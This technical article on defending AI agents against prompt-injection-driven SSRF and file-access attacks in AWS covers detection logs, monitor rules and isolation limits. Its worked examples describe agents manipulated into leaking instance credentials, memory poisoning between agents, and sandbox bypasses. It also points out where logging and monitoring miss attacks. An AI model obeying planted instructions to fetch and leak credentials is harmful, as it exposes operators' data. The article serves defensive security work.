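For weaker signs, such as a prompt that mentions AWS keys, it makes sense to keep a record without interrupting anyone. One such prompt means little on its own, but it may help explain a later alert from the same session.

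Alerts should also distinguish attempts from successes. Elastic's AgentCore rule raises an alert even if the model refuses, because the attempt suggests somebody is targeting the agent. A forbidden address in a tool call means the model complied, but the harness may still have blocked the request.

The response is better evidence of success than the request. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, counted an SSRF as confirmed if the response contained field names typical of cloud metadata or took over five seconds longer than a comparison call. In one confirmed case, the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the comparison call. Timing is weaker evidence than metadata in the response, because a server can be slow for many reasons.

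An attempt can succeed without a credential appearing in the output, as AgentScope's blind SSRF showed. If a request may have reached the metadata service, the operator should treat the credentials as stolen until other records show otherwise. If an AWS credential does appear in the output, the alert should record its key identifier but not the secret key or token. The identifier can't authorise anything by itself, but the operator can use it to search the cloud account's logs for what the credential did.

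## What do host, network and cloud logs show?

An operator may detect an attack from host, network and cloud logs even if the prompt and the tool call looked harmless. A program has to open a file to read it and make a connection to reach the metadata service, and an attacker has to use a stolen credential to gain anything from it. Logs can record these events however the request was worded. Each log covers only part of an attack, though, and several are off by default.

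### One metadata request from start to finish

Suppose a company's support assistant runs in a container on an EC2 machine that still answers metadata requests without a session token. A customer gets the assistant to fetch the name of the machine's role and then the role's credentials, which the assistant includes in its answer. Twenty minutes later, the customer uses the credentials from home to list the company's storage folders.

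| Time | Event | Where it may leave a record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The model requests the two fetches | The harness's log of tool calls |
| 10:00:01 | The URL tool connects to 169.254.169.254 | A monitor on the machine |
| 10:00:01 | The metadata service answers without a token | A count that AWS keeps for each machine |
| 10:00:05 | The assistant sends its answer | The web server's log, as an ordinary reply |
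| 10:20:00 | The customer lists the storage folders | The cloud account's audit log |

### File opens and connections on the host

A program opens a file or a connection by making a system call, a request to the kernel. A monitor that watches system calls gets the IP address the program is connecting to, so an unusual notation, a redirect or a changed host name doesn't hide the destination. It also covers code the agent runs and processes that continue after a tool call ends.

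Falco is an open-source monitor of this kind. According to Falco's *Default Rules*, its rule for metadata requests raises an alert when four conditions hold:

1. The connection is outbound.
2. The process that makes it is in a container.
3. The destination is 169.254.169.254.
4. The caller is not one that the operator has listed as legitimate.

Falco's alert includes the process, its parent process, the full command and the container. The rule matches only one address, so an operator whose machines use AWS's IPv6 metadata address would have to add that address. The operator also has to install the rule, because Falco classes it as "incubating" and loads only stable rules by default. In July 2025, 25 of Falco's 90 rules were stable.

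Some of the stable rules can detect path traversal. One detects attempts, successful or not, to read system settings or SSH keys through a path containing parent-directory components. It would miss a tool that follows a symbolic link to the same file, since that path may contain no such components. A second rule detects reads of sensitive files through any path, but exempts programs that normally read them. Another detects the creation of a link to a sensitive file, which was a necessary step in Beber's attack on the filesystem server.

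These rules cover well-known files, so they would not flag an agent opening salaries.xlsx in a neighbouring folder. Falco recommends writing extra rules for an application's own credentials. If a file tool runs as a separate process, an operator can also set an alert for any file it opens outside its base directory, other than the libraries it loads, since it should open nothing else there.

### Callers with a good reason

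AWS's programming libraries contact the metadata service routinely, so a useful rule needs exclusions. Falco has a second rule for EC2, with its own list of permitted containers. According to the documentation for version 0.40, the default for that list is "any container". The rule therefore applies only to containers but excludes all of them, so it can't raise an alert until the operator replaces the default. Someone who installs the rule without changing the list might take the lack of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong.

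Exclusions are particularly hard to get right for agents. The harness in the support assistant's container may need the machine's role to call a model. If the operator excludes the container, the rule also ignores the URL tool's requests. Excluding one program by name doesn't help if the harness and the tool run in the same Python process. The operator can avoid the problem by running the URL tool in its own container, where nothing needs the metadata service, so the rule needs no exclusions.

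Elastic's host rule *Unusual Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* links programs to their network connections to detect tools such as curl and Python contacting the metadata service. It excludes some command forms that legitimate software uses, including one with the header that Azure requires. An attacker on Azure must also send that header, so a command's form is weak evidence that it is harmless. A related rule, *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request*, exempts signed helper processes of the code editors Cursor and VS Code. This prevents false alarms on developers' machines, but coding agents may run inside those processes.

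The delay depends on how the monitor processes its records. Falco can check each system call as it happens. Elastic's first rule runs every five minutes and searches the last nine minutes of records. A similar rule from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, searches records between 10 and 70 minutes old. In the example, the customer might already have used the credentials by the time Splunk's rule found the request.

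### Flow, DNS and proxy logs

Flow logs record which addresses communicated over a cloud network, on which ports and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. AWS's flow logs omit traffic to and from the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, according to its *Flow log limitations*, so a search for that address will find nothing even if there was an attack. AWS also has a service that copies network packets to a monitoring machine, but its *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists metadata traffic as something the service can't copy.

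Flow logs are more useful for other internal services. They can record an agent's connection to a wiki at 10.0.0.8, or a series of short connections to many internal addresses as an attacker maps the network. They don't record requests to loopback addresses, since those never leave the machine. On AWS's newer, Nitro-based instances, each record covers a minute or less. AWS announced in June 2026 that the records can include the labels customers put on their machines (*Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata*). If the operator labels every machine that runs an agent, an analyst can find the agents' traffic without looking up each address.

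DNS logs record which host names a machine looked up. The support assistant fetched a numerical address, so there was no lookup to record. DNS logs help when an attacker disguises the destination with a host name, because the logged answer shows the address the name resolved to. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, reports machines that look up a name resolving to the metadata service, but only if they use Amazon's DNS server. Flow logs omit queries to that server, so an operator who wants to search those queries has to turn on a separate query log. The query log could also reveal data being sent out inside host names, as in Unit 42's attack on Code Interpreter, because it would contain many long names under one domain.

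A proxy log records requests that a tool sends through the proxy. For HTTPS sites it usually contains only the host name, because encryption hides the rest of the URL. The metadata address is link-local, so a proxy on another cloud machine that accepts a metadata request will contact its own metadata service. The attacker could then get the proxy's credentials instead of the agent's. The proxy should refuse and log such requests. Many HTTP clients can bypass a proxy for local addresses, in which case the proxy log does not record the request.

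### Counting requests without a session token

AWS leaves metadata requests out of its flow logs, but it counts those that arrive without a session token. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describes two counts for each EC2 machine. MetadataNoToken is the number of requests that used the older version of the service. MetadataNoTokenRejected is the number of requests to that version that failed after the operator turned it off.

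AWS introduced the counts to help customers find old software before requiring tokens, but the counts can also reveal an attack. In the example, the customer's two fetches add two to MetadataNoToken. That increase would be good evidence that something had changed if the count had been zero for months, but nobody would notice it if old programs on the machine added hundreds a day. AWS says that most applications make such requests when a machine starts or shuts down, so an increase at any other time is more suspicious.

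If the company had required tokens, the first fetch would have failed and the count of rejected requests would have risen. This count is one of the better signals because an operator can see an attempt that did no harm. An operator who has updated all the old software can set an alert for any increase.

Neither count includes requests with a valid token, so an attacker who can run code, or set the method and headers of a URL tool's requests, can get a token and avoid raising either count. The counts also don't identify the program that made the request. An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, suggests using AWS's packet analyzer to find the program. The analyzer runs on the machine, so the operator needs to install it before an attack.

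### Credentials used away from their machine

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records requests to AWS services, including the identity that made each request and the IP address it came from. The customer's request at 10:20 used the role's credentials but came from a home internet connection, where there is little reason to use a role that belongs to an EC2 machine.

GuardDuty checks CloudTrail for credentials used somewhere other than the place that received them. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists four findings for this. ECS is AWS's service for running containers, and Lambda runs short programs on demand.

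| Finding | Which credentials | Where someone used them |
|---|---|---|
| InstanceCredentialExfiltration.OutsideAWS | An EC2 machine's | Outside AWS |
| InstanceCredentialExfiltration.InsideAWS | An EC2 machine's | In another AWS account |
| ResourceCredentialExfiltration.OutsideAWS | An ECS task's or a Lambda function's | Outside AWS |
| ResourceCredentialExfiltration.InsideAWS | An ECS task's | In another AWS account |

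All four have high severity by default, although the two for other AWS accounts drop to medium if the other account belongs to the same organisation's group. The customer's request would trigger the first. AWS added the second in January 2022 because an attacker could previously avoid an alert by using the credentials on a machine in their own AWS account (AWS, 2022).

An attacker who uses the stolen credentials on the machine they came from, or on another machine in the victim's account, triggers none of these findings. The list doesn't mention AgentCore, so GuardDuty may not detect the use of credentials stolen from agents hosted there. An operator can test this safely by copying the credentials of a test agent with almost no permissions to a laptop and using them there.

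Companies that send their cloud traffic through an office gateway can get false alarms, because legitimate requests seem to come from outside AWS. AWS suggests suppressing the finding for the gateway's address. If activity from the same remote address continues, GuardDuty eventually treats it as expected and stops raising the finding. Operators therefore need to investigate the first alert promptly, because a persistent attacker may not trigger many more.

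Other GuardDuty findings use a machine-learning model to detect unusual requests, based on who made them, from where and for which operation. The model might flag an agent's role that suddenly retrieves passwords from AWS's secrets store. The finding for unusual attempts to take data covers only management operations, such as copying a whole database, so ordinary downloads of stored files would not trigger it. The Capital One intruder took data this way, by reading files that the role was allowed to read. AWS, Google and Microsoft leave logs of individual file reads off by default in their main storage services, so an operator may be able to tell that someone listed the folders but not what they copied.

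Google's Security Command Center and Microsoft's Defender for Cloud also raise alerts about suspicious activity in cloud accounts. Elastic's *GKE Pod Exec Cloud Instance Metadata Access* describes a rule for Google's managed version of Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The rule uses Google's audit logs and raises an alert when a command someone runs inside a container mentions the metadata service. Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod Exec Cloud Instance Metadata Access* covers Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's metadata services, and separates attempts to get credentials from requests for other details. Neither rule would detect the support assistant's request, because a URL tool can make requests without anyone opening a command session in its container.

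On any of these clouds, an operator can build a simple version of GuardDuty's check by comparing the source address of each request made with the agent's identity to the addresses of the machines that run the agent.

### Misuse that looks like normal work

An attacker who controls an agent can use its credentials without taking them off the agent's machine, by having the agent read files and call models. The agent's role is supposed to do both from that machine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that BeyondTrust, which found the package-name flaws in AgentCore's development kit, warned that an attacker's activity could look like legitimate application activity in AWS's logs. Torkura, of the security company Mitigant, reached the same conclusion after repeating Unit 42's attack from one test agent on another, because the steps that led to the second agent's memory looked like normal use of AWS.

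The whole test took about four minutes, and the attack itself took less than one. With its default settings, CloudTrail recorded some of the preparation, such as listing the agents and downloading the image. It did not record the most harmful steps, in which the first agent read the second one's memory, planted false information in it and sent it instructions. CloudTrail classes these steps as data events, which it logs only if an operator turns that logging on. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* adds that AWS charges for storing data events, so a small team may well have left the logging off.

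Even with data events enabled, only a small fraction of the recorded events came from Torkura's attack. CloudTrail also masked the text that the attacker planted in memory, so an investigator could prove that one agent had written to another's memory, but not what it wrote.

The missing content may be in AgentCore's own logs. BeyondTrust found that each part of the service keeps different records:

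| Part of AgentCore | What its logs contain |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Every shell command that a caller submits directly, by default |
| Code Interpreter | The submitted code and its output, but only after the operator sets up log delivery |
| Browser | Details of the session, but nothing the browser did in it |

In BeyondTrust's test, the Code Interpreter log contained the stolen credentials because the submitted code had printed them. An operator who turns this log on should restrict who can read it, since a reader could steal any credentials it contains.

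When a request's caller and location both look normal, the best remaining clue may be the resource it targets. A support agent constantly reads its own memory but has no reason to read the finance agent's. A rule that flags the first time an agent's role accesses another agent's resources would catch Torkura's attack with few false alarms, provided the agents rarely share resources. It would not catch an attacker who makes an agent misuse its own customers' files.

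Attackers may also try to turn the logs off. GuardDuty raises findings when someone disables CloudTrail or Bedrock model logging. An attacker with full control of a machine can more easily stop a monitor running on it, so the monitor should send its records elsewhere immediately.

### From an alert back to the tool call

A GuardDuty alert identifies a key and a machine, but the operator also needs to know which conversation exposed the key. In the example, an investigator could work backwards as follows:

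1. The alert gives the key's identifier and the EC2 machine that received it.
2. The host monitor's records show which processes on that machine contacted the metadata service. Credentials on EC2 usually last about six hours, so the search should go back at least that far.
3. One connection, at 10:00:01, came from the URL tool's container.
4. The harness's log shows which tool calls that container was running at the time.
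5. The tool call leads to the session, which contains the customer's messages and anything else the model had read.

Investigators can reliably match these logs to a tool call only if the harness records enough about the call. For each call, it should log the session, a call identifier, the resolved path or address, the process or container that ran the call, and the start and end times. Without the process or container, investigators have to match records by time alone. A service that makes five tool calls a second makes 300 a minute, so a flow record covering one minute could belong to any of them.

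Shared identifiers are more reliable than timestamps for matching records. BeyondTrust's sample CloudTrail record of a command in AgentCore includes a session ID and a trace ID, which identifies one request as it passes through several services. If the agent's logs contain the same IDs, an investigator can match the records exactly. Activity inside an AgentCore microVM is also easy to match because it belongs to a single session.

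Credentials can carry an identifier too. CloudTrail records a session name with each use of a role. When many conversations share one machine's credentials, that name identifies only the machine. If the harness requests separate temporary credentials for each conversation and puts the conversation's ID in the session name, every later use of a stolen key can be traced to the conversation that leaked it. The URL tool must not have access to the machine's own role, or an attacker can take the shared credentials instead.

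### The sources compared

| Source | What it records | What it misses | How soon it can alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host monitor | File opens and connections, with the process responsible | The conversation behind them, and any callers the operator has excluded | Seconds with Falco, or up to 70 minutes with Splunk's rule |
| Flow log | Connections to other machines, including internal ones | Metadata requests, loopback traffic and all content | Minutes |
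| DNS log | Host names and the addresses they led to | Requests to numerical addresses | Minutes |
| Proxy log | Destinations that the tool requested through the proxy | Connections that bypass the proxy | Immediately, and the proxy can block the request |
| Count of tokenless requests | How many metadata requests lacked a session token | Requests with a token, and the program responsible | Minutes |
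| CloudTrail | Uses of a credential, with the source address | The metadata request itself, and data events unless the operator turns them on | Minutes after someone uses the credential |
| GuardDuty's credential findings | Credentials used outside AWS or in another account | Use from the same machine or account | Usually minutes after the first use elsewhere |
| AgentCore's own logs | Submitted commands and, once set up, code and its output | What happens inside a browser session | Minutes, if the operator has written an alert |

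## What limits the damage when a forbidden request gets through?

Some limits reduce what any request can reach, whether or not anyone recognises it as bad. They still apply when a path check has a bug, a model follows a planted instruction or a detector misses the request.

An agent that summarises web pages for a company's staff might run on an EC2 machine and call a model at an outside provider. Its file tool saves summaries in one folder, and its URL tool uses an API key to open articles in a news archive. The machine also holds a colleague's export of customer records, and its role can read every storage folder in the account. An internal wiki runs at 10.0.0.8.

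Suppose a planted web page gets the model to make any call the attacker wants, and the tools' own checks fail. The URL tool lets the model set methods and headers, so session tokens don't protect the role's credentials. With no further limits, a forbidden file read returns the customer records or an API key. A forbidden fetch returns a wiki page, and a few fetches in a row return credentials that can read every file in storage. The attacker can then use the URL tool to send any of this to a public server.

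### Fewer files within reach

The operator can start by running the agent in a container, a group of processes that the kernel gives its own file system. That file system holds the agent's software, its keys and the summaries folder, which the operator mounts (makes visible) from the machine's disk. The kernel resolves every path within that file system, even if the path contains two-dot components or symbolic links. The prefix and link errors in the reference filesystem server would have exposed little in such a container, because the neighbouring folders would not have been there.

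A forbidden read can no longer return the customer records, but it can still return earlier summaries and the keys, which the agent needs for its work. Moving the keys into environment variables wouldn't hide them, since Linux also makes a process's environment variables available as a file.

A container shares the host machine's kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape from it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates code better, which matters most for agents that run code. Neither stops an agent from reading files that the operator mounts, so mounting a whole home directory to save time puts the SSH keys back within the agent's reach.

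The kernel refuses every write to a read-only mount. The summariser only needs to write to the summaries folder, so the operator can make everything else read-only, including the agent's own code. A forbidden write can then plant a false summary, but it can't replace a startup file or a tool. Programs outside the container should still not trust the summaries folder. If an attacker creates a symbolic link there, a backup program that follows it will resolve it in the host machine's file system, not the container's.

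Separate user accounts can protect some of the keys. The operator runs the harness under one account and the tools under another, and lets only the harness's account read the model provider's key. The operating system then blocks the file tool from reading that key, however the model writes the path. A forbidden read still returns the news archive's key, because the URL tool needs that key and runs under the same account as the file tool.

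### Fewer places to connect to

A firewall rule on the machine can drop all traffic from the container to private and link-local addresses. The kernel applies the rule to the destination address of each connection, so disguising the address in a URL doesn't get around it. The rule has to be on the machine itself because AWS's security groups, the firewalls around its virtual machines, don't filter requests to the metadata service. The rule also needs an exception for the DNS server, which usually has a private address.

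A forbidden fetch of the wiki or the metadata service now fails, but the attacker can still make the URL tool send the news archive's key to a public server.

To prevent that, the operator can block all outbound connections except those to a proxy that allows only approved sites. The block is essential because a program can ignore its proxy settings. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes a similar arrangement for AgentCore's browser. A firewall reads the unencrypted site name at the start of an https connection and drops the connection if the name isn't on the list. A client can fake this name, so the article recommends adding rules for IP addresses and DNS.

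Broad entries weaken an allowlist. An entry for amazonaws.com lets an agent use AWS's services, but it also covers public storage that any AWS customer, including an attacker, can create. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* gives a policy for private connections to S3 that blocks requests to storage outside the company's organisation.

The allowlist stops a forbidden request from reaching the attacker's server, though the request may still reach an approved site where anyone can post. But the allowlist also stops the summariser from opening most of the pages that staff ask about. The operator will probably leave it out and instead make sure the agent has no data an attacker would want.

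### Credentials with fewer permissions

Firewall rules can get lost, for example when someone rebuilds a machine from an old image. The metadata service would then return the role's credentials again, so the role's permissions should be narrow too.

If the summariser copies its summaries to S3, its role needs permission only to add files to one folder. An attacker with the role's credentials could overwrite summaries but couldn't read any files. If the summaries stay on the machine, the agent doesn't need AWS's services, and the operator can remove the role. A metadata request then returns the machine's name and network settings, but no credentials.

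A narrow role helps only if the operator attaches it to the right program. BeyondTrust (2026) points out that AgentCore's Runtime, Gateway and Code Interpreter can all use the same roles, so an operator can easily give an interpreter a role meant for a gateway. That role may let the interpreter read stored passwords, which it does not need to do.

Policies can also restrict where credentials work. AWS uses the term "data perimeter" for rules that allow only trusted identities to reach trusted resources from expected networks. If such a rule covers the summariser's role, credentials copied to the attacker's laptop won't work there, so the attacker has to keep using them through the agent's machine.

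An agent that serves many people is harder to restrict, because a single role has to include the permissions all of them need. AWS's approach is to pass the requesting user's identity along with each request, so that the database or other service applies that user's permissions. According to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026), AWS says that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries." That claim is reasonable when a salesperson's agent asks a database for finance records, but a planted page could still get the agent to send out the salesperson's own contracts. The boundary is also weaker for document search, where AWS's example relies on a filter in the application. AWS recommends separate document collections for stricter isolation.

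### Brokers that hold the key

The news archive's key is still in the container, but a credential broker can remove the need to keep it there. The URL tool sends its request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request to the archive and returns only the article. The tools' account then has no key it can open, so a forbidden read can't expose one. An attacker can still request articles through the broker while they control the agent, but they can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

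The operator has to set the broker's destinations in advance. The Strands memory tool sent the operator's key to whatever server the model named, and a broker that did the same would be just as unsafe. The operations the broker permits also matter, because a broker that lets an agent send any email from a user's account gives an attacker much of the access the password would.

Products differ in how much they withhold from the agent. Teleport, an access-management company, offers a proxy that attaches a signed identity token to each outbound request. According to AWS, its AgentCore Identity stores users' tokens in a vault and API keys in AWS's secrets store. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* explains that AgentCore Identity can also log in to other services with a private key that stays in AWS's key service, which signs the login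 request.

AWS released its newest broker, IAM Credential Broker, as a public preview on November 29, 2026, for services such as Salesforce, Snowflake and other companies' clouds. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that the broker keeps the original credentials but supplies the application with short-lived access tokens or API keys. An attacker who reads a token can use it until it expires, and an API key may work until somebody replaces it. After the user approves access once, the broker renews tokens in the background, which spares the user repeated prompts but also benefits an attacker who controls the agent.

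### Amazon's identities for agents

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced that every agent and sub-agent would get a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Several agents often share one role, so AWS can't tell them apart, and the preview addresses this problem. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* explains that AWS now bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent. Operators can use the identities in access policies and see them in CloudTrail.

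A summariser and a finance agent with the same role could therefore have different permissions, but only if the operator writes a policy that separates them. Attackers can also steal the credentials that prove an identity to outside services. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that the signed tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, but an administrator can reduce this to one hour. The preview natively supports AWS's managed Kubernetes service and AgentCore's Runtime and Gateway. The summariser runs on an ordinary EC2 machine, so its operator would probably have to move it to benefit.

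### How well isolation claims hold up

AgentCore's Code Interpreter has three network modes. The table compares them, based on the April 2026 tests by Gebala.

| Mode | Where code could connect | Host names it could look up |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Any public address | Any |
| Sandbox | S3 only | AWS's own |
| Private network | Services that the operator had connected | Any |
| Private network with a DNS firewall | Services that the operator had connected | Those on the operator's list |

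Sandbox mode used to allow DNS queries for outside names. Amazon said this was intentional, because programs have to look up S3's address before they can use it. For complete isolation, it recommended private-network mode with a DNS firewall, according to The Hacker News. Amazon's position looks less settled in the timeline from BeyondTrust, which reported the behaviour in September 2025. Amazon released a fix that November, withdrew it within weeks and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the gap on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

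Amazon also stated that private-network mode "provides complete network isolation." That is true only if the operator adds the DNS firewall, because AWS's DNS server otherwise forwards queries even from a network with no route to the internet.

Connecting an agent to a private network can give an attacker more targets. According to AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, the main purpose of the connection is to let agents use internal databases and services. An agent that reads strangers' web pages usually doesn't need them, so the operator should use security groups to block its access.

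If the network has a route to the internet, an agent can bypass a DNS firewall by connecting directly to an IP address, because the firewall checks only names. In *Network architecture*, a worked design for coding agents, AWS accepts this risk for a "confused agent" but not for a sophisticated attacker. That distinction is doubtful for prompt injection, because anyone who writes the planted text can include an IP address in it.

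Sandboxes for coding agents have had gaps too. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI using the vendors' own code repositories. Anthropic patched its agent several times, but Meged could still recover secrets without connecting to an attacker's server. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Keeping the secrets out of the agent's environment would have protected them, but an outbound allowlist would not have, because the harness was supposed to publish its results.

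OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of paths, so its protection depended on the list being complete. Files written in one stage of a job could also influence a later stage that trusted them. A container that holds only the necessary files doesn't depend on such a list, but if the stages share a folder, files from one stage can still influence a later stage that trusts them.

### What tighter limits cost

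Most of these limits barely affect the summariser's work, because it never needed the customer records, the wiki or a cloud role. An allowlist is the exception, because it restricts which sites the summariser can read. AWS's managed web search for agents raised its limit to 100 domains per list in August 2026, according to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026). That may be enough for an agent that follows medical journals, but it is a tiny part of the web.

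Approved pages may not load properly if they need resources from domains that aren't approved. HKU SPACE AI Hub notes that AWS's documentation site depends on several other domains, including cloudfront.net. Any AWS customer can publish content under cloudfront.net, so an operator who approves the whole domain to fix the page also gives an attacker somewhere to receive data.

A coding agent can work with a fairly short allowlist, since it mostly needs a code-hosting site and a few package registries. AWS's design logs unapproved lookups for one or two weeks before blocking any, so the operator can add missing sites. But all agent sessions share the list, so a site approved for one project is open to every other project. The design costs about $145 to $150 a month. A firewall that inspects connections would also cover requests to numerical IP addresses, which skip the lookup, but it would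 add about $274 a month for each endpoint. File limits are harder for this agent, because a read-only mount can't protect build scripts that it is supposed to edit.

The hardest case is an agent that needs both private data and the open web, such as one that compares a company's sales figures with its competitors' announcements. The operator can split the work between one agent that reads the web and writes notes, and a second agent that has no web access and combines the notes with the sales figures. The notes may contain planted instructions, but the second agent can't contact the attacker's server. It also can't check a doubtful claim on a competitor's site. If the operator lets it send questions to the first agent, an attacker could use those questions to extract the sales figures. Limiting the questions to company names from a fixed list would greatly reduce that risk, but the second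 agent could then ask for little more than another set of notes on the same company.
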